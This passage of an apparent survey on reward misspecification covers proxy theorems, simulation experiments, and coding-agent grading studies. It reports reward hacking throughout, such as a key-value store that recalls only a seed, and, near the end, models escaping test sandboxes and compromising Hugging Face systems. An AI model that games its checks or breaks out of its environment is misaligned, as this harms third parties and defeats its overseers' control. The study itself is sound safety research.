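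The condition also comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it includes the claim that losing the unmentioned feature would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful because it shows what a defender of an incomplete proxy would have to dispute. They could argue that people would be no worse off with every unmentioned attribute at its floor, or that the system will stop well short of the proxy's maximum. Neth concedes that the second reply has some force, because the theorems describe only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. In the recommender example, a system that stopped halfway would have done people some good.

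### Do all attributes compete?

A third defence is that the unmentioned attribute does not compete with the others. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every attribute uses some of the budget, so the robot can always gain by cutting one that the proxy ignores. Outside the model, some attributes are by-products of others. For example, a student who studies for a test usually understands more afterwards, even if nobody rewards understanding.

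Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study a gentler version of the problem in which an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N dimensions of quality, and an evaluation covers only K of them. They take the idea from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang's agent does not care only about its score. It acts as if it gave each dimension a weight of

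λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the dimension, and (1 − λ)w if it does not,

where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the score drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. It does not have to abandon them.

For example, suppose quality has two dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluation covers only one of them, also with a weight of 1. The best division of 100 units of effort is 50 and 50. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 on the measured dimension and 20 on the other. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99 and 1, and as λ approaches 1, it approaches the complete neglect of the unmeasured dimension described in Theorem 1. Total quality falls from 14.1 under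 the best division to 13.4 at λ = 0.5 and 10.9 at λ = 0.9, and approaches 10 as λ approaches 1. In this example, the agent with λ at 0.5 loses only about 5% of the achievable quality, and most of the loss occurs when the agent cares about little besides the score.

Wang and Huang also allow for work on one attribute improving another. If careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, then rewarding accuracy alone will also improve coherence somewhat. They argue that this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unmeasured dimension is not perfectly tied to the measured ones. This seems right, but it doesn't establish how large the distortion is. How serious an omission is depends on how much effort the omitted attribute takes to maintain and how little it improves as a by-product of work on the others.

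### Naming every attribute and weighing them wrongly

Attributes that a proxy leaves out can suffer because nothing in the proxy protects them, but including every attribute is not enough to make the proxy safe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this for "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

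Under such a proxy, a strong optimiser at least ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. But the frontier can include very poor states. Cross and colleagues prove that when the attributes are bounded, some tradeoff proxy takes U to a given level or below, whatever the details of the optimiser, if and only if some point on the frontier has a U that low. In one of their examples, an AI system runs a restaurant, and the attributes are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both attributes still lead the system to sacrifice satisfaction completely for more meals.

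In the recommender example, the worst states on the frontier put the whole budget into one attribute and have a U of 10. A proxy that counts all four attributes can therefore do as badly as one that counts only revenue. A less extreme mistake is to give diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two attributes. Diversity and well-being then each end at 0.70 instead of 0, and U ends at 15.48, still well below the starting 18.

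When the proxy names all four attributes, some choice of weights is right, and a designer who finds it gets the full 20. But when the proxy leaves out well-being, maximising the proxy drives well-being to zero, and no formula for the other three attributes can then get U above 17.32. Theorem 1 also applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, whereas Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful tradeoff proxies exist, and they say their results do not show how likely training is to produce one.

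### Rooms that a cleaning robot can skip

Leaving an attribute out of a proxy does not always cause harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows why with the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A designer might write a proxy that leaves out one or two of the rooms.

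Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if a change of policy can raise one reward while lowering the other. The proxy [1, 0, 0], which counts only the attic, is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. The robot might never clean the kitchen, but raising its score can't leave the owner worse off, because none of the eight combinations of rooms scores higher on this proxy than a combination the owner prefers.

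Skalse and colleagues conclude from this, as a rule of thumb, that a designer can leave out attributes that together matter less than any one of the attributes included. The vase robot's proxy breaks this rule because it includes tidiness, worth 6, and omits a vase worth 15.

The kitchen also avoids the outcome Theorem 1 would predict, because cleaning it doesn't prevent the robot from cleaning the other rooms, so the robot gains nothing by leaving it dirty. If the robot had time for only two rooms, it would always neglect the kitchen, but the owner would still get two clean rooms, the best possible result. Neth's Minimal Balance fails in this case, since one of the best feasible outcomes leaves the only unmentioned attribute at its minimum.

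However, [1, 1, 0] is unhackable only because the robot has just eight policies to choose from. Suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy is to always clean the kitchen, and another is to clean only the attic, half the time. The proxy gives the first policy 0 and the second 0.5, but the owner values them at 1 and 0.5, so the proxy is now hackable.

The general theorem is that a proxy is nearly always hackable once policies can vary continuously. It covers any environment with a finite number of states and actions, and any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that some policy in the set stays in it when its action probabilities are changed slightly in any direction. On such a set, if neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same value, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies in exactly the same order as the true reward.

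The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, where the weight is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If policies are points in a space whose coordinates are these weights, then all the policies with the same value under a given reward lie on a flat surface, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Two rewards that rank policies differently have surfaces tilted at different angles. Near any point where the surfaces cross, there is a wedge of policies that score higher than the policy at that point under one reward but not under the other. Any open set containing that point also contains part of the wedge.

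Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies within some small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor gives all the policies the same value. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite in these environments.

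The theorem assumes neither a budget nor diminishing returns, so it is far more general than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results, but it doesn't show how large or how likely the harm is. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair of policies, even if the two are almost equally good or no training process would ever find them. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and note that it also covers harmless cases, such as a policy that would solve climate change but scores badly at washing dishes.

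The theorem also does not distinguish missing attributes from slightly underweighted ones. If the robot can act at random, the proxies [1, 1, 0.9] and [1, 1, 0] are both hackable. But when the robot prefers the wrong policy under [1, 1, 0.9], the owner loses at most a tenth of a room, while under [1, 1, 0] the owner can lose almost a whole room, because the robot would give up a clean kitchen for a 1% chance of a clean attic. Hackability does not measure the size of this loss, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to use either proxy.

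### Designers who do not have the list

All these models start from a complete list of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designer chooses J of L known attributes and leaves out the rest because passing all L on to the robot would take too much engineering and thought. Neth studies incomplete proxies mainly because some features are hard to measure, as when a department knows that significance matters but counts papers anyway. The first step in Wang and Huang's procedure for finding an evaluation's weak points is to identify all N dimensions of quality.

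A designer who is unaware of an attribute cannot take that step. Theorem 1 still applies, because the robot will drive the attribute to its minimum whether the designer left it out on purpose or never thought of it. But a designer who never thought of the attribute cannot tell that the theorem applies, and cannot check whether the attribute has a tolerable lower bound or whether Actual Balance holds. The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove within the model, and Neth's replies to them, also assume that the list of attributes is given.

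A designer who has never thought about community well-being would think the proxy in the recommender example is complete, because it includes all three attributes they know of. They would calculate a starting utility of 12: 3 for revenue, 3 for engagement quality and 6 for diversity. The system then nearly doubles revenue and engagement quality and slightly reduces diversity, so that all three end at 5.77. The designer records a utility of 17.32, a gain of more than 40%. Meanwhile, well-being has fallen from 6 to 0, and U, which includes well-being, has fallen from 18 to 17.32.

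Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, let the true reward vary freely from one outcome to another, without using a list of attributes. In one example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages on an energy grid. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. An engineer who notices this can add a penalty for it, and Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can typically patch a particular failure once they have identified it. But they argue that there are too many possible failures for anyone to list and exclude in advance.

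## Experiments with rewards written in the wrong terms

The theorems about omitted attributes don't show how much harm an omission does in practice, because training usually stops before the proxy reaches its maximum. Simulations can help estimate that harm because researchers can write both the proxy and the true reward, train systems on the proxy alone, and score them on both.

### Nine proxies in four simulations

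Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind in 2022. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in a COVID epidemic, dosing insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. They varied the optimisation pressure mainly by changing the size of the trained network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task.

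"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) sorts proxy rewards by three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy has the same terms as the true reward but the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error uses different terms from the true reward to capture the same concept. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

| Task | Kind of error | What is wrong with the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
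| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Misweighting | Penalises harm to health too little | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Leaves out political cost | Yes, suddenly |
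| *Riverraid* | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| *Riverraid* | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Ontological | Health risk replaces cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

In the sudden cases, networks above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

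Their "ontological" category covers more than incomplete ontologies. It includes rewards that omit a term, such as political cost, and rewards that replace one term with another, such as commute time with average speed. As with the vase, an ontology is incomplete in the strict sense only if no new formula over the same records could repair the reward.

### Average speed and the car that never merges

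In the traffic simulation, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a straight road. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the trained network controls a few. It sets each car's acceleration based on the positions and speeds of that car and its immediate neighbours. The true reward depends on average commute time, which the proxy replaces with average speed.

In a traffic experiment, networks controlling cars that had to merge onto a main road were rewarded for high average speed, which seems close to interchangeable with short average commute time. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. This raised average speed, because the cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down for merging cars. It also raised average commute time, because the passengers on the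 ramp were stuck.

Suppose ten cars all drive at 25 metres per second if the tenth one merges. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 and it stays at 0, so the average speed rises to 27. Over three kilometres, every trip takes 120 seconds if the tenth car merges. If it doesn't, the other nine trips take 100 seconds, but once the tenth car has waited ten minutes, the average trip time is 150 seconds and still rising.

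A new formula would fix this, because the simulator tracks every car and so has enough information to work out how long each trip takes. Averaging the speeds loses that information. The scope error is closer to true incompleteness, because no formula that uses only speeds near the merge can determine whether traffic elsewhere is moving or stopped.

### Political cost and the price of insulin

The COVID simulation uses data from Austin, Texas. Each simulated day, the network receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The proxy reward combines infections with the severity of the restrictions. The true reward also includes political cost.

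Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which scored very well on the proxy. But the rules came when the public could see few signs of an epidemic, which Pan and colleagues count as politically damaging because it may cause unrest. When they increased random testing, which gave the network more information about the epidemic, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

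The reward omits political cost, and the networks increased it to make gains elsewhere, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict. The simulation may well record enough to correct the omission. It tracks both the restrictions and the number of intensive-care patients, so a designer who thought of the problem could penalize strict rules while hospitals are quiet. In a real city, though, public anger probably depends on many things that health departments don't record.

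In the diabetes task, the network receives four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, and decides every five minutes how much insulin to give. The proxy is a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient who can't easily afford it, counting about $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin and the expected cost was higher. At those prices, an extra unit of insulin saves money only if it lowers the chance of an emergency visit by more than about 1 in 4,200.

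Whether this counts as a failure depends on the patient. Someone who can afford the insulin and wants only to stay healthy would prefer the larger network's treatment, and for that person the proxy is close to the target. The records again include nearly everything needed to compute the true reward, since they list every dose and lack only the prices.

### A wrong reward that did no harm

The *Riverraid* case shows that a reward can look badly wrong and still work. Players score points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues rewarded the network for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less, but they also flew better and survived much longer, so they earned more points from checkpoints and their scores went up.

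The one exception was that some agents found a bug in the simulator that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues. The plane stays alive and doesn't shoot, so it earns the same high proxy reward as a skilfully flown plane, although it reaches no checkpoints.

### How much nine cases can show

True reward fell in three of the four ontological cases, one of the four misweighting cases and the one scope case. This sample is too small to show that wrong terms are more dangerous than wrong weights. If the four harmful cases among the eight ontological and misweighting proxies had been distributed at random, three or more would have been ontological about 24% of the time. Pan and colleagues also designed each proxy by hand, so the counts partly reflect how severe they chose to make each error.

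One of the harmless results also depends on how they applied the pressure. The table covers larger networks, but when they instead trained a *Riverraid* network for longer on the misweighted proxy, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Counting that case as harmful makes the comparison three out of four against two out of four.

The experiment gives better evidence that a bad proxy leads to worse results when the agent is more capable. In five of the nine cases, larger networks ended with a lower true reward. In the traffic task, letting the network set acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

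Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward can miss a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation for each network over 30 runs, once very early in training and once at the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower in the trained networks but still high, and true reward fell anyway. Only the traffic proxy based on average speed had a negative correlation.

Each correlation compares different runs of the same policy, but training changes the policy. Under any fixed insulin policy, for example, a week with fewer emergencies is probably both safer and cheaper, so risk and cost rise and fall together. Switching to a policy that gives more insulin every week can still lower the risk and raise the cost.

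Pan and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could detect the bad policies without access to the true reward. The monitor measured how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy, usually one from a small network. Its score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One version scored 81% and 89% on two sets of misweighted policies, but only 53% on the average-speed proxy and 45% on the one without political cost. Another version scored 71% and 88% on those two proxies, but did worse than the first on both misweighted sets. No single monitor worked well on every set, though each set had only 10 to 23 policies, so the ranking of the monitors is uncertain.

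### What software tests leave out

Pan and colleagues could measure the damage because they had written the true reward themselves. Nobody has a formula for good software, so researchers who study AI coding agents compare automatic scores with human judgement. In an open-source project, a maintainer decides whether to merge a contributor's proposed change, called a pull request. Automatic graders instead run unit tests, which check the code's output on chosen inputs.

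METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two large software projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and graded the results with tests that the original human contributors had written. The agent, which didn't see these tests, passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

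| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems outside the core function were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed, so in this small sample, passing was almost no help in predicting the quality of documentation or formatting. METR estimated that making a passing pull request fit to merge would take 26 minutes on average, on tasks that had taken the original maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

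The failures in the table have different causes. Many projects already have tools that check formatting, so adding a line to the grader would close that gap. Documentation is harder because it is ordinary prose and, as METR points out, it is hard to write a test for its quality. If the grader's terms cover only inputs and outputs, good and bad documentation get the same description, so the ontology is incomplete in the strict sense. In the one run that passed the tests with a faulty core function, inputs and outputs were the right terms for describing the fault, but the tests didn't include a case that would reveal it.

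### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study with better judges. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests that check whether an AI system has resolved each one. METR asked four active maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human pull requests that the projects had merged.

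The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written pull requests, so some of their disagreement with the tests arises because they don't always agree with a project's earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score. Roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

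The maintainers rejected some code over style and project standards, which the tests did not cover. They rejected other code because it broke something else in the project or did not resolve the issue, and better tests could have caught those problems. METR asked the maintainers to ignore whether the agents had written adequate tests, which favors the agents in the comparison.

Theorem 1 suggests that as models get better at passing the tests, quality the tests do not measure should get worse. The evidence for this is weak. The maintainers' rate did rise more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). Most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which these tests leave out. Code quality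 may have improved because it comes with general skill or because the developer trained for it separately.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models are also old now; the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Tests can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Such a test distinguishes between programs that people value equally, which is a fault in the grader but not a missing concept. Such faults seem to have been rare in METR's study, where maintainers looked at failed pull requests for 27 issues and found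 a valid pull request for only one of them.

### Grading for mergeability

A grader can include more of what maintainers care about if someone writes it down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a list of criteria. A solution gets zero if it misses any of the "blockers", the criteria a maintainer would insist on. The other criteria only add to the score.

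In one of the tasks, the agent has to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. A correct solution sends every line of a warning through the function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error output. Both versions currently print the same text to the same place, so no test of the program's output can distinguish them. Their output would differ only if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, because the agent's version would still print the remaining lines to the old place.

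A grader that only runs the program has an incomplete ontology in the strict sense. A grader that reads the code avoids this problem, and Lu and colleagues use a language model to check the code against written criteria. They also replace some kinds of judgement with a mechanical check. To see whether an agent's own tests are useful, they run them on the original, broken code, where the tests should fail. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but a test can fail on the old code and still miss most bugs.

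The developers also tested their criteria by looking for bad solutions that would pass. Each task's author did this by playing a lazy or adversarial programmer, and Devin searched for more. This is a good way to find criteria that are too loose. It works less well when the criteria omit a quality that neither the author nor Devin has thought of, because they need some idea of what makes a solution bad before they can look for one.

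Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) raises the standard again, with 43% more blockers and a new emphasis on thoroughness. A thoroughness criterion covers something the instructions leave out but an agent could infer from them and the existing code. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

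Eight models scored within 11 points of each other on the previous version of the benchmark (43.9% to 54.6%), but their scores spanned about 28 points on the new one (17.7% to 45.5%). Claude Opus 5.5 fell by 9 points and remained first, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The new criteria are only part of the reason, because the new tasks also come from more projects and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Still, the ranking based on the shorter list of criteria was a poor guide to performance on a longer list and harder tasks.

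Someone could describe the bug in the parallel part of the program by writing an ordinary test, so it is not a case of missing vocabulary. The agent had the same chance to find the bug, since it could see the code.

Mergeability is a proxy too. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition wrote a reference solution that differs from the change the project adopted, often because reviewers had found subtle errors in the original. In one case, an AI agent checking the tasks found a security vulnerability in the project's own version. A benchmark that scored changes only by whether maintainers had accepted them would have counted the vulnerable code as correct.

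### When the grader is also the reward

Developers also use tests, written criteria and reward models to train their systems, and an omission should do the most harm in training. Wang and colleagues sort the ways language models exploit such rewards into four levels. At the lowest level, a model learns surface features that tend to win approval, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. At the second, it reaches the right answer with invented reasoning. At the third, it manipulates the judge's biases, and at the highest, it interferes with the tests, logs or tools that produce the score.

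Of these failures, invented reasoning is the clearest example of an incomplete ontology, at least when the checker receives only the final answer. A reward model that overrates long answers receives the whole text but has learned the wrong function of it, and rewriting the tests is a form of tampering.

Most earlier experiments with learned rewards seem to be of the wrong-function kind. Pan and colleagues mention one in which an agent playing *Pong* learned to hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point. In another, a model trained too hard on a reward for summaries wrote summaries that people thought were worse. Both reward models probably had the information they needed, because the point is visible on the screen and the quality of a summary can be judged from the text. Pan and colleagues also mention a game of hide-and-seek whose designers had not included a penalty for leaving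 the play area. The hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly, which one extra line in the reward would prevent.

METR and Cognition graded finished systems, so their coding studies don't show how much damage omitting a criterion does in training. A low score for documentation could come from training that never rewarded it, from a lack of skill, or from instructions that didn't mention it. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, the first on a full set of criteria and the second on the same set without the documentation items, and compare what they write. Wang and Huang's model predicts that the second copy would put less effort into documentation.

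### Requirement gaps and model gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general way to sort failures in AI-written software. In its setup, an agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, assuming certain operating conditions. A requirement gap is a difference between the written requirements and what people want. A model gap is a difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones, where "model" means a description of the environment, not a language model. An evaluation gap occurs when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks the written requirements under the assumed conditions, often because the tests don't cover every case.

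The main example is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An AI agent that was supposed to speed one up produced a version that had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule from a starting number, called a seed. The agent's version kept only the seed and recalculated each value on request, so it would have lost any real customer's data.

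Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. The model gap is that the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. The requirement gap is that nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. They admit they had not thought to.

It is less clear that the evaluator lacked the vocabulary. It already compared the values returned with the values stored, so testing with random values would have exposed the trick without any new requirement. Krentsel and colleagues would answer that the requirement would still be missing, which is fair, because another program could exploit its absence in a different way. For example, if values were not required to survive a crash, a store might return every random value correctly during the benchmark and then lose them all in a crash.

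Another of their cases involves large neural networks made up of many smaller ones, called experts. Engineers try to share the work evenly among the experts, but an AI optimiser improved its score for even sharing by sending some of them no work at all. A requirement missing from the score fully explains this failure. As with the cars that never merged, the average improved because the system stopped serving some of those it was meant to serve. A new formula could fix the problem, provided the records include how much work each expert gets.

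Krentsel and colleagues say that the requirement gap can arise from omission, ambiguity, conflict or change, so it covers more than incomplete ontologies. If the requirements include both a strict speed limit and encryption of every message, without giving priority to either, then every term is present and only the weighting is missing. The model gap is closer to the example of Alice's lava. The evaluation gap is a fault in the evaluator, with no concept missing. Krentsel and colleagues include the tests in SWE-bench Verified here because an audit found that 7.8% of the solutions those tests had accepted failed the developers' full tests.

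Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 surprising results from AI research. They separate systems that game a training signal from systems that break a constraint their developers thought was secure, and note that their categories overlap somewhat. Because they chose the cases for being surprising, the collection shows that both behaviors occur but not how often.

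A security incident from July 2026 shows how hard it can be to attribute a failure to a single gap. An OpenAI model being evaluated on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and, looking for the benchmark's answers, compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the task rewarded solutions without requiring the model to work them out inside the environment, and the testers had wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated. The score's ontology was incomplete, since it counted a stolen answer the same as an honest one, but the break-in would have been just as serious if it had earned no points.

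In the other incident, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment in three of 141,006 runs and accessed the systems of three organisations. Their instructions had told them that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Krentsel and colleagues also list a requirement gap here, because the instructions did not require the models to stop when the environment contradicted what they had been told. This stretches the idea, because after almost any accident someone can name a rule that would have forbidden it. If every such rule counts as a missing requirement, calling something a requirement gap explains little. Anthropic described the incident as mainly an operational failure.

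Designers can close every gap in a specification if the world it describes is small enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so designers can specify the right output for each pair and prove that the circuit produces it. This specification covers only the arithmetic, and heat, timing and power consumption would each need separate requirements.

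Osei's cleaning grid is another such world. When time runs out, any dirt the robot has dealt with is in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's grip. Osei proves from this that the rise in the proxy always equals the number of patches delivered to the bin plus the number hidden or still held. The retrained robot raised the proxy by 3, with two patches delivered and one still held. If a designer caps the number of hidden and held patches at K, deliveries therefore fall short of the rise in the proxy by at most K. The guarantee holds because Osei built the grid and knows the dirt can go to only those three places. If the room had a window, the robot could throw dirt out of it and raise the proxy without making a delivery or incurring a penalty.

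## Whether a longer specification could close the gap

A designer who worries that a cleaning robot will throw dirt out of a window can add a line about windows, then more lines about drains, cupboards and pets. Perhaps a long enough list would cover everything that matters. The argument that it would not has three premises:

1. Designers cannot list every contingency.
2. Some of the contingencies they leave out matter to people.
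3. A system that optimises hard enough will bring some of those about.

If all three are true, a capable system with a fixed reward will eventually do something its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A "complete contingent contract" specifies what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare it to a perfect reward function and point out that people can almost never write one. Even a simple promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out exceptions that both sides assume, such as not requiring delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

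Contracts have gaps because people fail to think of some circumstances and decide that others are not worth the cost of drafting. They also leave out facts that a court could not observe or verify, or that nobody can describe unambiguously. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these reasons in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

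Not all of these reasons show that a longer list would fail. A designer limited by the cost of drafting can write more if they have more money, but money is less useful when they haven't thought of something, because they don't know to include it.

Lengthening a reward specification by adding whatever is easy to measure may also widen the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a car repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can easily count repairs but not honest diagnoses, so the mechanics tell customers they need unnecessary repairs. The owner might do better to stop paying per repair. Similarly, a precise reward for speed could make a self-driving car show less consideration for other drivers, because consideration is much harder to reward.

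### Unawareness

In the usual Bayesian account of learning, someone starts with a full list of possibilities and uses evidence to rule some out. Columbus could consider drowning, turning back and reaching India, but he could not have included finding a new continent. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models a list that grows. Karni and Vierø build the list from the acts and consequences a person knows about, and each possible state of the world assigns one consequence to every act. Two acts and two consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine.

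Karni and Vierø derive a rule for updating beliefs after such a discovery. The probabilities of the old states shrink in proportion to make room for the new ones, so their relative odds stay the same. Someone who gave two outcomes 80% and 20%, and then discovers a third that they think deserves 10%, should now give the first two 72% and 18%. The rule doesn't identify the third outcome, so it can't help a designer who has to write the reward before discovering it.

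Discovering a new act instead splits each old state into several, because the old state left open what the act would lead to. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all growth in awareness is of this kind, an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart. This closely fits the definition of an incomplete ontology. A designer who has never thought about vases already has the description "tidy", which covers both rooms with whole vases and rooms with broken ones, and adding entries about dust will not separate the two.

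Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that people cannot control which contingencies they are aware of, but seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. A designer can therefore have good reason to think that a list of contingencies is incomplete, and even some idea of where, without being able to complete it.

A designer can sometimes account for causes that nobody has listed by specifying a result, as long as the ontology includes that result. Karni and Vierø recount that French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about yellow fever but didn't know that mosquitoes spread it. If someone had paid them according to how many patients stayed free of the disease, the bowls would have lowered their pay even if the terms didn't mention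 bowls.

### Contracts written in payoffs

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) takes that idea much further and makes the best objection to the argument from unlisted contingencies. Its "irrelevance theorem" gives conditions under which people who cannot describe future contingencies can do as well as if they could. The main condition is that they can forecast how good or bad the future might be for each of them, and with what probability. They write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details afterwards.

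In the simplest case, a seller will supply one good to a buyer next year. One good will be worth v to the buyer and all others nothing, but neither of them can say today what that good is. They agree that next year the seller will describe a good, and the buyer can accept it and pay v or refuse it and pay nothing. Since the seller gets paid only for the right good, the seller will offer it. They can divide the gain between them with a payment at the start.

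Contracting is harder when the price has to depend on a value that no court can check. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) sets out a procedure for this case. The buyer reports the value, and the seller can challenge the report. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine and chooses between two deals that the seller has designed. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100 but reports 60. The seller offers a choice between buying at 80 and not trading. Someone who valued the item at 60 would refuse to trade, but this buyer gains 20 by buying, which exposes the lie. If the report were honest, no pair of deals would make the challenge succeed, and the seller would have to pay a fine twice as large as the buyer's. Both sides therefore expect honest reports and no challenges.

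Other economists mainly disputed whether people can commit to such a procedure. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the buyer would have a reason to make valid challenges fail. But then the buyer and seller would both prefer to cancel the contract and split the money. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore built a model with a vast number of possible states, in which renegotiation makes such mechanisms worthless. Maskin replies that their result depends on people being indifferent to risk. If the seller dislikes risk, the fine can be a coin toss in which the seller either pays the buyer a huge sum or receives one. The buyer gains nothing on average, but the seller still wants to avoid the toss.

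### What a fixed reward lacks

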